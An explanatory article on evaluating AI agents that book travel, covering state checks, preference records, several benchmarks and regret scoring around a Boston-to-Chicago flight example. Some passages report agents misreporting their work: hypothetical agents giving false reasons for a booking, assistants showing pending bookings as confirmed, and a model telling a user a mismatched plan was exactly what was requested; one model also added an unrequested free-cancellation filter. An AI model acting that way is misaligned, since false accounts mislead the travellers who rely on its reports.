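# Evaluating agents that book travel and act for people when there is no single correct result

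## Why success at booking a trip has no single correct answer

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as searching, filling in forms, booking and paying. Evaluating an agent usually means giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. Scoring is easy when a task has a ground truth, which is a correct result that does not depend on the evaluator's opinion, such as the answer to a sum. Booking a trip has many acceptable results and many bad ones, and two sensible people can disagree about whether the same ticket is acceptable.

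Part of a trip can still be scored as right or wrong. A hard constraint is a requirement whose violation makes the outcome unacceptable, such as arriving before a meeting. An evaluator can test for it with a state check, a program that runs after the agent finishes and inspects what changed in the booking system, such as whether a reservation exists, in whose name, and for which flight. A soft preference, such as a later departure or a lower fare, is something the user would like but will trade against other things. A state check can show the departure time and the fare, but not whether this traveller would have paid more to leave later. Most of the difficulty in evaluating booking agents lies in judging these trade-offs.

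### The agents now on offer

Several companies began selling such agents to the public in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced Muse on 8 September. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that reads a user's email, books travel, fills in forms and pays with the user's card. A separate system, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet, allows low-risk tasks and asks the user before anything consequential. Muse uses the infrastructure of a company named Duffel to search for, book and change flights, and can also use an airline's own website in a built-in browser (Caribbean News Digital, *Meta lanza nuevo agente de IA*).

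OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots, which can make travel arrangements among other tasks, as CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Lola is an AI assistant from Steve Hafner and Paul English, who co-founded the travel search site Kayak. The press often describes it as Booking.com's, whose parent company, Booking Holdings, backs it. Motta (2026), in *Lola, i co-founder di Kayak lanciano un assistente AI*, describes a service that suggests hotels, restaurants, events and activities at live prices and lets the user compare and book them in one conversation.

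OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "learn what matters to you, get things done your way", and Lola's selling point is personal recommendation. Both companies promise results that suit a particular person, not just completed forms, so testing their claims requires more than the state check.

### Three flights to Chicago

Suppose a traveller in Boston tells an agent, "get me to Chicago on Tuesday for a 10 a.m. meeting, cheap but not horrible", and three flights have seats.

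| Flight | Price | Leaves Boston | Arrives Chicago | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180 | 05:30 | 07:15 | nonstop |
| B | $320 | 07:00 | 08:45 | nonstop |
| C | $210 | 06:00 | 09:25 | one |

All times are local. Chicago is an hour behind Boston, so A and B each take two hours and 45 minutes, and C takes four hours and 25 minutes.

Flights A, B and C all pass a state check for arrival before 10:00. Flight A is the cheapest but probably means getting up at about three in the morning. Flight B costs $140 more and leaves 90 minutes later. Flight C is between them in price and departure time, but it lands 35 minutes before the meeting, after a connection that could go wrong.

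C also shows a weakness in the check. The traveller has to be in a meeting room at 10:00, but the program checks only when the plane lands. C may work if the meeting is in an airport hotel, but if it is across the city, the traveller will probably be late. An evaluator could rule out C by requiring arrival by 09:00, but that would not settle the choice between A and B.

### Why nobody can write the answer key

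The most obvious reason is that people usually leave out most of what they want. The Boston traveller did not mention luggage, the return journey, who is paying, or whether flying in on Monday night would be acceptable. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a trip within company policy, which leaves open whose policy applies and which restrictions govern the booking. Longer requests only partly help. Booking.com told OpenAI that customers of its AI trip planning used to type just "Myrtle Beach" and now write things like "I want to go to a quiet beach in September with my dog". An evaluator can check the month and the hotel's policy on dogs, but the customer hasn't said how quiet the beach must be or whether they would accept a less quiet one for a shorter drive.

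Suppose the traveller did list every wish. People would still weigh the same wishes differently, and a little arithmetic on the three flights shows how much this matters. Let *h* be what an extra hour before departure is worth to the traveller in dollars, and let *s* be what they would pay to avoid C's connection and late arrival. Ignore everything else and take A as the baseline. Then:

- B is better than A by 1.5*h* − 140.
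- C is better than A by 0.5*h* − 30 − *s*.

B beats A when *h* is above roughly $93. C is best only when *h* is between 60 + 2*s* and 110 − *s*, and that range is empty once *s* exceeds about $17. So for anyone who minds the connection even moderately, the choice depends on whether an hour in bed is worth $93. A student paying their own fare may value it at $20 and should fly A, while a consultant whose client pays may value it at $200 and should fly B. Both choices are right, but an answer key that names one flight would mark one of them wrong.

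Travelers faced this dilemma before AI agents existed. Fortune's *This startup is bringing travel agents back from the grave* (2016) gave the choice between the cheapest flight and a more convenient departure as an example of the confusion that booking sites had created. The startup, an earlier company of Paul English's that was also named Lola, offered on-demand access to human travel agents. A good human agent can ask questions and get to know a client, but travel experts disagree with one another too, so an evaluator cannot simply treat one expert's verdict as ground truth.

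Some preferences, unlike unstated wishes, do not exist yet when the traveller makes the request. "Cheap" has no number attached to it until there are fares to compare. Someone who expected to pay $400 may find B cheap, but start to resent the extra $140 on learning that A costs $180. Similarly, few people have a settled view on whether a 05:30 departure is "not horrible" until they are looking at one. Even an evaluator who interviews the traveller carefully beforehand will miss preferences that form during the conversation with the agent.

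After the trip, the traveller who took A can report on the alarm, the empty terminal and the two spare hours in Chicago, but not on B, which they never flew. B might have sat on the runway until nine, or it might have left on time and the traveller would have been sharper in the meeting. Judging that A was the right flight requires knowing how B would have gone, and no evaluator can have the same person take both flights on the same day. Sending different travellers on different flights would yield averages, which are useful for comparing agents but do not settle which flight was best for this traveller.

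The correct answer can also change as seats sell and fares move. An answer key that was correct on Sunday afternoon may name a flight that nobody can buy by Sunday evening, and two agents that take the same test an hour apart may face different options. Later price changes also affect how a finished purchase looks. In one of OpenAI's examples for dots, a television that the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The agent notices, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The original purchase was probably not a failure given what anyone could have known that day, but judged by the later price, it cost $300 too much. An evaluator has to choose which standard to apply, because the booking record doesn't determine it.

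These obstacles call for different remedies. Better questions can reveal preferences the traveller has but did not mention. A frozen copy of the fares gives every agent the same options. After both steps, a traveller may still have no settled preference, two travellers may still value sleep differently, and no one can experience the flight they turned down. Evaluators who treat "no ground truth" as one problem tend to freeze the fares and then assume that each task has a correct answer.

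Everyday phone tasks pose the same problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Agent-E*, tested agents on an actual Android phone with 25 tasks in five real-world scenarios, and had people evaluate the recorded screenshots and actions. Because such tasks "often lack a binary success flag or a ground truth trajectory", the researchers used a rubric, a written list of criteria that a rater marks as met or unmet. Some criteria are milestones, such as "opened Maps", and others reward exploration, such as "viewed more than one review". On the resulting Satisfaction Score, earlier agents reached only about 50 to 70 percent of human satisfaction.

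The models behind those agents are now old, but the measurement problem remains even as models improve. The rubric was a sensible response to it, but both quoted criteria describe what the agent did along the way. An agent that opened a fares page and compared three flights to Chicago would earn this kind of credit whether it then booked A, B or C. Despite its name, the score also counts criteria and does not come from users reporting whether they were satisfied.

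### Outcome, justification and presentation

Satisfaction is ambiguous because a user can be pleased or displeased with three separate things. The outcome is what the agent did, such as which seat it booked, on which flight and at what price. The justification is the reasons it gives for the choice, which may be false or may not support what it booked. The presentation is how it lays out the result for the user, including the order, the length and what stands out. These overlap a little (leaving C's connection out of the message is arguably a fault of both justification and presentation), but a user can easily be pleased with one and displeased with another.

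In the first case, the traveller is paying their own fare and would gladly get up at three to save $140. The agent books A, which is a good outcome. But it says it chose A because A is the only nonstop flight, which is false, since B is nonstop too. Its message is a long log of searches in which the 05:30 departure appears once, near the bottom, so the traveller has a fair chance of missing the plane.

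Suppose the agent instead books B for the same person. It explains that $140 buys 90 minutes of sleep before a meeting, that the traveller asked for "not horrible", and that B lands with more than an hour to spare. This is a decent argument given what the agent knew, but the outcome is still poor for someone who would rather have kept the money. The presentation is also poor if the agent puts this explanation below a block of fare codes and leaves the price to the last line.

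An agent that books flight C can present the booking well and get everything else wrong. It gives the traveller a tidy card with the times, the price, a map and a cancel button, but says it chose C because it was the cheapest option, when A costs $30 less. The traveller may be delighted with the booking on Sunday night and not see the problem until the plane lands at 09:25 on Tuesday and the meeting is across town. Users sometimes report satisfaction with tasks that failed.

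A single rating from one to five combines the traveller's reactions to the flight, the argument and the card, so an evaluator who sees a four cannot tell which of them the traveller liked. A developer who wants a five may find the card easiest to improve. The reactions also affect one another. A traveller who is annoyed by the $320 may accept it after hearing the reason, and it is unclear whether the evaluator should count that as a better result or as a more persuasive argument.

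### The parts that do have a right answer

Some parts of a booking can still be marked right or wrong. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of Travelport, a company that connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies, told Mills, "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close." He said the city, day and time all have to be right. Nambi Palanivelu of the consulting firm Cognizant added that an AI can reason and recommend, but "the system of record has to commit". Both men sell services to this market and were speaking in a video series that Cognizant presents, but that hardly matters here, because whether the airline has a reservation is a matter of fact. The time can be checked against the request if the traveller named one, but the Boston traveller gave only the hour of a meeting.

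Agents make some booking errors that evaluators can score without knowing the traveller's tastes. 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026) cites a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller going to Naples, Italy. The article also warns that assistants sometimes display a booking as confirmed while it is still pending. It gives no figures for how often either error happens, and it attributes neither to Lola, Booking.com's assistant.

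For the trip to Chicago, an evaluator can fix a fair number of such items in advance:

- The ticket carries the traveller's name and Tuesday's date.
- It runs from Boston to Chicago and lands before 10:00.
- The agent bought one ticket and not two.
- The charge on the card matches the price that the agent quoted.
- If the traveller asked to approve the payment, the agent waited for the approval.

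Logs help with the last of these. Constantin notes that Meta says every action Muse takes leaves an audit trail. Even the justification is partly factual, because anyone can check the fares the agent saw to see whether A is the only nonstop flight or C is the cheapest.

A single task often has some parts that can be checked against a correct answer and others that can't. Mills describes a cancelled flight with 200 passengers, some of whom need new bookings and others partial refunds, across several currencies, jurisdictions and time zones. The fare, the rules and the law determine the correct amount the airline owes each passenger, though working it out may be laborious and mistakes can bring regulatory penalties. But the best replacement flight depends on what each passenger prefers, as it did for the Boston traveller, and the agent may have to make that choice for up to 200 people.

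## Recording what the user wants and how firmly

The first step in testing a booking agent is to write a record of what the user wants in each test case. The agent never sees this record. It sees the request and can learn the rest only by asking or looking things up. For the Boston traveller, the record would need at least the address of the meeting, the value of an extra hour before departure, how much the traveller minds a connection, and what they would accept if the ideal flight doesn't exist. It should also include which of these details the traveller would mention unprompted.

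*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) uses hidden records of this kind in tests that include booking flights and hotels. Each synthetic user has 27 attributes. The researchers store these separately from the conversations, and the agents being tested cannot read them. At the start of a test, the agent lacks 40 to 60 percent of the useful attributes.

The record also has to include how firm each wish is, because the student and the consultant could both have written "later departure, low fare".

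### Where the record comes from

The cheapest method is to have a language model invent the users. It can write thousands of travellers, and each record is correct by definition because no real person exists to contradict it. But invented people may not resemble real ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used model-written personas to forecast US presidential elections and answer opinion surveys, and the results deviated significantly from the real ones. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites findings that the way a researcher prompts for personas changes how stereotyped they are, and that bias can grow when a persona combines traits that rarely occur together. None of this evidence concerns travel, but a model asked to invent a student on a budget may write someone who never minds a 05:30 flight, and the test would then reward agents that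 rely on the same stereotype.

An evaluator can interview real people instead, but they often cannot say what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer directly, or ask for examples or an explanation first. Nobody answered all ten directly. Participants stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples, and in 75 percent after an explanation. The study was small and did not cover travel, but it suggests that an interviewer should show travellers real departures and fares before asking about them.

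People also misjudge what they would pay. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that compare hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Significant bias was common in consumer and transport research, and the meta-analyses cited in the review put its effect on stated willingness to pay at a factor of between 1.2 and 3.13. The Boston traveller might tell an interviewer that an extra hour before departure is worth $120. Flight B is the right choice if the hour is worth more than roughly $93. The traveller should therefore still take B if $120 is too high by a factor of 1.2, which makes the true value $100, but should take A if the factor is 3.13, which makes it about $38.

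Many of the studies found bias in the total amount people said they would pay, but not in the rate at which they traded one feature for another. The dollar value of an hour is a rate of this kind, so an evaluator could probably reduce the bias by showing the traveller pairs of complete flights and working out the value from their choices, rather than asking for a figure. Some researchers also draw one of the choices at random and make the participant pay for it, assuming that people answer more truthfully with money at stake.

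Real requests from a company's logs show which trips people take and how they ask for them. Invented requests and interviews may not show this accurately. Logged requests leave out some of what the user wants, though, and the evaluator usually cannot ask the user about it. Past behaviour can fill some of these gaps, but only if the evaluator makes assumptions about why the person made each choice.

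### Four types of preference and a score

*ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, that records firmness in some detail. It sorts preferences into four types:

- An unstated but firm preference exists from the start, but the user reveals it only when the agent asks. If the outcome misses it, it scores 0.
- A flexible preference still earns partial credit when the outcome misses it, between 0.3 and 0.7 in the travel tasks.
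- An unachievable preference is one that nothing on offer can satisfy. The user has a fallback, but mentions it only after the agent reports the problem. An outcome that meets the fallback scores 1.
- A triggered preference forms only when the agent brings up a particular feature, such as a fare that includes a checked bag.

For each preference, a function r(outcome, preference) returns a number from 0 to 1. The outcome score for one booking with *n* preferences is the average:

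outcome score = [r(outcome, preference 1) + … + r(outcome, preference *n*)] / *n*

If the trip has several bookings, the travel version averages their scores. The stricter perfect-outcome score is 1 if every preference scores 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the Boston traveller decides to fly in on Monday evening after all and asks the agent for a hotel room. The invented record below has one preference of each type. The agent could book a downtown hotel at $185, five minutes' walk from the meeting, with a queen bed and no early breakfast. Or it could book an airport hotel at $170, 40 minutes from the meeting, with a king bed and breakfast from 06:00.

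| Preference | Type | Downtown hotel | Airport hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten minutes' walk of the meeting | Unstated but firm | 1 | 0 |
| King bed (0.6 if missed) | Flexible | 0.6 | 1 |
| Under $150, will settle for under $200 | Unachievable | 1 | 1 |
| Breakfast before 07:00 | Triggered | 0 | 1 |
| **Outcome score** | | **0.65** | **0.75** |

The downtown hotel scores (1 + 0.6 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.65, and its perfect-outcome score is 0. The airport hotel also fails the perfect-outcome test, but its average is higher even though it misses the traveller's only firm preference. In this scheme, missing a firm preference only means scoring zero on that item, so firm preferences are weaker than hard constraints. Evaluators who use the formula should test hard constraints first and leave them out of the average.

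ACCORD contains 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. For each shopping scenario, the researchers picked a product from a simulated store with more than a million items and worked backwards to a person who might want it. Each travel scenario requires two to four bookings, with around 14 options per booking. A language model simulates the user. It holds the record and follows the rules about when to reveal each preference.

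The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met every preference in 29.1 percent of shopping scenarios and 21 percent of travel scenarios. Its average scores were much higher, at about 0.76 and 0.81. The gap between the two measures depends partly on how many preferences each record contains. ACCORD's shopping records average about five and its travel records about eleven. An agent that meets each preference with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, will meet all five about 33 percent of the time, but all eleven only about 9 percent. The lower travel figure therefore does not show that agents understand travellers less well than shoppers.

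All five models are old, and the breakdown by preference type is more useful than the ranking. In shopping, with a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 on firm preferences and 0.23 on triggered ones. In travel, it scored 0.88 on firm preferences, 0.65 on triggered ones and 0.61 on unachievable ones. Requiring the models to state before each step whether they were unsure what the user wanted made little consistent difference.

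The 0.93 score for flexible preferences in both halves is not comparable with the other scores, because an agent that ignored these preferences entirely would still get partial credit. Errors by the simulated user also account for some of the low scores on triggered preferences. It was supposed to reveal such a preference when the agent mentioned the right feature, but in checks of its replies, it failed to do so in about a quarter of these cases.

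### Inferring wishes from past behaviour

Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MapSatisfyBench*, built 500 test cases from anonymised logs of people using map services. They reconstructed each user's full need from what the person did before and after the request, identified what the request had left out, and then removed any wish for which the agent could have found no evidence before it replied. This filter is fair to the agent, but it also removes wishes that an agent could discover only by asking.

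One request in the set is "Go to a charging station near MixC", a shopping centre in Ningbo, China. From the logs, the researchers added three unstated preferences: a station attached to a car park, a driving route, and a station of the TELD brand. Each preference has a weight based mainly on the share of the user's past actions of the same sort that support it. The formula adjusts this share for how recent the evidence is, whether the habit is growing, and whether it fits the current session. TELD accounted for 38 of the user's 94 recorded actions involving charging-station brands, or 40 percent, and multiplying that share by 1.2 gives the published weight of 0.4851.

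Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 12 models on unstated needs, with 0.72, compared with its 0.91 on stated needs. Missing information explains only part of the gap. When Bai and colleagues gave two models the user's profile and history directly, the models' scores on unstated needs rose by only 2.6 and 3.7 percent.

It is harder to establish whether the unstated needs are real. The 40 percent share does not account for what proportion of the stations along this driver's routes TELD operates. If TELD runs 40 percent of them, a driver who stops at random would produce roughly the same record, whereas if it runs 10 percent, the driver is seeking the brand out. The formula gives both drivers the same weight. This user had also told the assistant to check for a TELD station first, which is much better evidence than the count. The researchers had experts review the records but did not ask the users.

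*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this problem in general. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. An observer who assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

The same mistake is easy to make with flights. Suppose the Boston traveller flew A last month, and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely to value an hour before departure at $20 or at $200. A common model of choice, which Freedman and colleagues also use, gives each available option a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably people pick what is better for them. The evaluator sets β to 0.02 per dollar and considers only flights A and B. B is worth $110 less than A to the $20 traveller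 and $160 more than A to the $200 traveller, so the first would choose A about 90 percent of the time and the second about 4 percent. After seeing the booking, the evaluator should be about 96 percent sure that this is the $20 traveller (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.04)).

But if B had sold out, both travellers would have flown A, so the evaluator learns nothing from the booking and should still be at 50 percent. An evaluator who doesn't know that B had sold out will confidently record "prefers cheap early flights", and the test will then penalise any agent that books the later flight the traveller wanted.

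In simulations on small grids, Freedman and colleagues found that an observer's mistakes about which options a person had were often harmless, with a median loss of zero. The worst losses came when the observer wrongly believed a better option was available and also overlooked options the person did have. In the extreme case, the observer inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. This combination can easily occur with travel logs, because seats sell out and company booking tools hide fares. Evaluators who use past bookings should therefore save the list of options and prices the traveller saw each time, and give little weight to bookings without one.

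*Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents can infer preferences from a history, on a much larger scale. It has 11,400 cases, with an average of about 40 past actions each, and covers 14 attributes. The attributes and places come from a large Chinese travel platform, but the histories are simulated. The researchers wrote a profile for each user and had a language model act it out by clicking on, saving and booking places. Some clicks are random noise, but every saved or booked item matches the profile, so no traveller books a poor hotel because the good one is full. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent finds a pattern in a history, but not whether real bookings reveal what people want.

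GPT-4.1 satisfied every requirement in 0.5 percent of the hardest cases. Only 3.1 percent of its plans passed the general checks on format, accuracy and feasibility that apply to every user, so the low score is weak evidence about how well it handles preferences. A more useful result is that an agent the researchers trained needed about two rounds of questions on easy tasks, three on medium ones and five on hard ones to do as well without a user's history as it did with one. Real histories are messier, so they would probably save fewer questions.

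### Three tables for a group's trip

People who travel together also change what they ask for as they negotiate. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by keeping three tables for each traveller. The original table holds what the person wants at the start. The inferred table holds what the agent believes they want. The agreed table is a copy of the original with up to two compromises that the person has accepted. The 650 tasks involve groups of two to six people, and the agent has to draw out their preferences in a group chat.

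Every preference has one of four strengths. Meeting a "must" adds 2 points and meeting a "prefer" adds 1, while violating a "reject" costs 2 and violating an "avoid" costs 1. An unmet "must" costs nothing, so it is not a hard constraint despite its name. The main scores follow from the tables:

- Completeness is the share of the agreed tables that the agent has correctly written into its inferred tables.
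- Group utility is the average number of points per traveller, measured against the agreed tables, minus a penalty for splitting the group up.
- Fairness is the lowest traveller's points divided by the highest traveller's, times 100.

Suppose Ana and Ben plan a weekend in Chicago. Ana must see the Art Institute and prefers a comfortable hotel. Ben must go by train and prefers Cantonese food. The agent persuades Ben to fly, so "must go by train" becomes "must fly" in his agreed table. The agent then books a flight and meets all their other requirements and preferences. Ana and Ben each get 3 points under the agreed tables, so group utility is 3 and fairness is 100. Ben gets only 1 point under the original tables, which lowers group utility to 2 and fairness to 33.

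GroupTravelBench reports the figures from the agreed tables, so an agent that talks Ben out of the train scores as well as one that finds a good train. That is defensible if Ben really changed his mind, but people also give in to end a discussion. Since the original table already exists, an evaluator can score the trip against both tables and report the difference as the amount given up in the compromise.

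The inferred table is useful because it lets evaluators score an agent's record of what people want separately from the plan it delivers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded 64 percent of preferences correctly and Qwen3.6-Max only 31 percent, yet their group utility was fairly close, at 10.47 and 9.66. GPT-5.1 also recorded 31 percent, but its utility was 7.21. Agents can evidently satisfy a group without identifying most of its preferences, perhaps because sensible default plans suit many people. However, no model produced a feasible itinerary more than 12 percent of the time, so most of this utility came from trips that nobody could have taken as planned.

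### Gold options and fully stated wishes

A record is easiest to score against when it has one gold option, the only result that counts as fully correct. ACCORD's travel half works this way, as does UserBench, the older benchmark that its tasks come from. Each set of candidate hotels or flights contains exactly one that satisfies every preference. For the Boston traveller, an evaluator could make B the gold option by adding "leaves at 07:00 or later" to the record. But this assumes that the extra sleep is worth $140, which the real task leaves open.

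Scoring against a single gold option marks some good answers wrong. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) gave shopping agents 662 tasks, each written around one target product, but also accepted any other product that met all the listed requirements. Of the 1,838 correct answers, 83 (4.5 percent) were not the target and would have failed if only the target counted. The researchers checked all 17 such answers from one model by hand and found no errors. The share is small because each task has about ten requirements drawn from the target, and few other products meet them all. A request like "cheap but not horrible" rules out far fewer options, so scoring against a gold option would probably reject many more acceptable answers.

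If the evaluator copies the whole record into the request, the agent has nothing to ask, and the test measures only search. In Saracay and colleagues' benchmark for recommending clothes, films and books, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6 percent of the time when it had to learn them in five turns of conversation with a simulated user. Some of the drop reflects the scoring, because the simulated user had to pick one exact item from the agent's five recommendations, often without having learned enough to tell them apart. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the 94.3 percent would badly overestimate how well the agent handles ordinary requests.

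Du and colleagues found a smaller gap by tagging each requirement with where the agent could learn it. GPT-5.4 met 88.1 percent of the requirements in the request, 69.8 percent of those in the user's profile and 70.9 percent of those it had to ask about. Almost every model opened the profile, so the models mostly had trouble using the information. The tags take little work to add, and they let an evaluator see whether an agent failed to ask, failed to look or ignored what it had learned.

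If the simulated user can answer every question about its hidden wishes, the agent's best strategy is to ask about everything at once. Saracay and colleagues observed GPT-5.2 asking a median of nine clarifying questions. Real travellers would lose patience, and they could not answer some of the questions anyway. The record should therefore mark which preferences the user can state when asked and which they can state only after seeing options or hearing an explanation.

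## Checking the booking and choosing where to run the test

With a record of what the traveller wants, an evaluator can run the agent and check what it did. The state check comes first because it establishes what the agent changed. The evaluator then tests the hard constraints, and compares the outcome with the other flights on sale only if it passes both checks. TripScore, a benchmark for travel plans, builds this order into its scoring with a feasibility gate, which a plan must pass before its quality counts. Averaging all the checks would be worse, because a low fare could then make up for a ticket in somebody else's name.

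### Checks for the Chicago trip

The checking program needs copies of the booking system's records from before and after the run. It lists every difference between them and compares the list with the changes that the request allowed. For the Boston traveller, these are one new ticket and one payment. A program that only looked for the right ticket would miss a second ticket bought after the first payment seemed to fail, or a return flight that the agent cancelled by mistake. The checking program should rely on the records rather than the agent's closing message.

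Suppose the agent buys each of the three flights without making a mistake, and the record shows that the meeting is across the city from the airport.

| Type | Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | One new ticket, Boston to Chicago on Tuesday, in the traveller's name | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| State | One charge, equal to the fare the agent quoted | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| State | No other change to bookings, cards or account details | Pass | Pass | Pass |
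| Hard constraint | Lands before 10:00 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hard constraint | Lands by 09:00, leaving an hour to reach the meeting | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A and B get the same result on every check, even though A means getting up at about three and B costs $140 more. The checks also don't measure the risk in C's connection. C fails the 09:00 rule only because of its scheduled arrival, so a version of C that landed at 08:55 after a very tight connection would pass, as B does.

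An evaluator could add a minimum connection time or a rule against departures before 06:00, but each rule turns a preference into a hard constraint. That is right only if the traveller would refuse any flight that broke the rule, and the student would happily take the 05:30 flight.

### From valid plans to good ones

Early travel benchmarks tested only hard constraints. In TravelPlanner, released by Jian Xie and colleagues in 2024, agents had to plan trips of several days from a fixed database, within a budget and other limits. A plan passed only if it met every constraint, and GPT-4's plans passed 0.6 percent of the time. Later that year, Yilun Hao and colleagues used a language model to translate each request into formal constraints, then gave these to a solver, a program that searches for a combination that satisfies them all. Their success rate was above 90 percent.

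The solver did so well because each request contained all the information needed to determine the verdict. On the Chicago trip, it would find A and B equally quickly and have no basis for choosing between them.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a grade between pass and fail. Each search returns one best option, three correct ones, ten wrong ones and five that are incomplete or irrelevant. A correct option satisfies every preference and scores 0.8. The best option also satisfies every preference but is the most cost-effective, and it scores 1. Anything else scores 0.

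If the Boston traveller's only recorded wish were to land before 10:00, A would score 1, and B and C would score 0.8 each. B would still get 0.8 if it cost only $5 more than A.

The choice of 0.8 also affects which model ranks higher. GPT-4o picked the best option 20.4 percent of the time and another correct one 15.7 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the best option 26.0 percent of the time and another correct one 5.8 percent of the time. At 0.8, GPT-4o scores 0.33 and Claude scores 0.31, but Claude would lead if a correct option that was not the best earned less than about 0.57. An evaluator who uses fixed grades should try several values and see whether the ranking holds.

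Scores rose sharply when Qian and colleagues let the models name several options and counted only the best one. GPT-4o went from 0.33 to 0.71, even though it uncovered fewer of the user's preferences (15 percent instead of 27). Naming more options evidently made up for asking less. Offering several options may be acceptable for an agent that recommends flights, but an agent that pays for one has to choose, so the stricter score is the relevant one for booking.

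*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) went further and ranked every valid plan. Its database covers trips to 20 US national parks, with more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers taken from real booking data. The hiking permits and tours are invented. Each simulated user has hard constraints, such as a total budget, and one goal. The goal is either to optimize a single number, such as the lowest price or highest review score, or to get as many features as possible from a wish list.

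For each task, a program works out the full set of valid plans:

1. It lists the hotels, flights and permits that meet the requirements for each item.
2. It forms every possible combination of them.
3. It removes combinations that break a joint limit, such as the total budget or the driving time from airport to hotel.
4. It scores each remaining plan on the user's goal.

The researchers dropped tasks with too few valid plans and tasks where at least 20 percent of the plans tied for best. They reported an acceptable rate and an optimal rate. The acceptable rate is the share of tasks in which the agent recommended a valid plan. The optimal rate is the share in which its best recommendation ranked near the top of the valid plans; in the table, this means the top 10 percent. The table's last column is the optimal rate divided by the acceptable rate.

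| Model | What the trip includes | Acceptable | Top 10 percent | Share of acceptable plans in top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Hotel | 96.5% | 77.5% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | Hotel and flight | 89.9% | 56.5% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | Hotel, flight and permit | 74.3% | 40.0% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Hotel | 89.4% | 63.4% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Hotel and flight | 68.1% | 27.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Hotel, flight and permit | 54.3% | 35.7% | 66% |

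GPT-5 was the best model tested, but only about half of its valid plans for the most complicated trips ranked in the top tenth of all valid plans. Choosing a valid plan at random would achieve that about 10 percent of the time, so the agents were clearly optimising, but not thoroughly. The two harder levels have only about 70 tasks each, so differences of a few points there could be chance. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better, but a pass-or-fail test would not have shown how far the valid plans fell short of the best ones.

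Much of the gap came from searching too little. GPT-5's valid plans were in the top 5 percent more than 80 percent of the time when one search was enough to find the best plan, but around 60 percent of the time when the task needed more than five searches. In one example, the user wanted the cheapest possible August trip from New York to Yellowstone. GPT-5 sampled midweek dates across the month but also filtered for free cancellation, which the user had not requested and which may have hidden cheaper offers. Claude Sonnet 4 tried two arbitrary sets of dates, chose hotel nights that did not match the flights, and told the user that the plan was exactly what they had requested.

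COMPASS can identify the best plan because none of its users has to weigh one goal against another. In COMPASS, the Boston traveller would ask for the cheapest flight that lands by 09:00, and A would be the right answer.

### Regret and the list of what was on sale

A place in the top 10 percent does not show how much a traveller lost. Among 200 valid plans, the twentieth cheapest makes the top tenth whether it costs $5 or $300 more than the cheapest. Regret measures the loss directly:

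regret = value of the best available option − value of the chosen option

Both values are for this particular user and in the same units. "Available" covers only options that meet the hard constraints and that the user could have bought when the agent made its choice. With C ruled out by the 09:00 limit, the earlier formula for the value of B gives these results:

| Value of an extra hour before departure | Regret if the agent books A | Regret if the agent books B |
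|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $110 |
| $90 | $0 | $5 |
| $100 | $10 | $0 |
| $200 | $160 | $0 |

An answer key would switch from A to B at roughly $93 and mark the other flight wrong. Regret gives a small penalty near that point, where the choice hardly matters, and a larger one where it matters more. Regret also helps when the record is uncertain. Earlier studies found overstatement, so the traveller who told an interviewer $120 might value the hour at anything from $38 to $120. Booking A then has a regret of at most $40, and booking B at most $83. An evaluator can report those limits without knowing the exact value.

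The calculation needs a complete list of what was on sale. Suppose another airline had a nonstop flight D for $230, leaving at 06:45 and landing at 08:30. For the consultant, who values an hour at $200, D is worth $200 more than A, while B is worth $160 more. Booking B therefore has a regret of $40. But if the evaluator compiles the list from the agent's own searches, and the agent never looked at that airline, B appears to have no regret, so the agent would get a better score by searching badly.

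The opposite mistake is to include D after its last seat has sold, which penalises the agent for missing a flight that nobody could buy. COMPASS avoids both errors because its database is closed and a program can search all of it. On the live web, an evaluator can compare the booking only with the options that somebody found. If those options were all available, the true regret is at least as high as the measured regret.

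### Rubrics when nobody can list the options

Some requests have too many possible results to list. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a one-day itinerary for Palo Alto, which could include almost any combination of places in almost any order. Their Satisfaction Score turns the rubric for such a task into a single number:

Satisfaction Score = criteria met / criteria set

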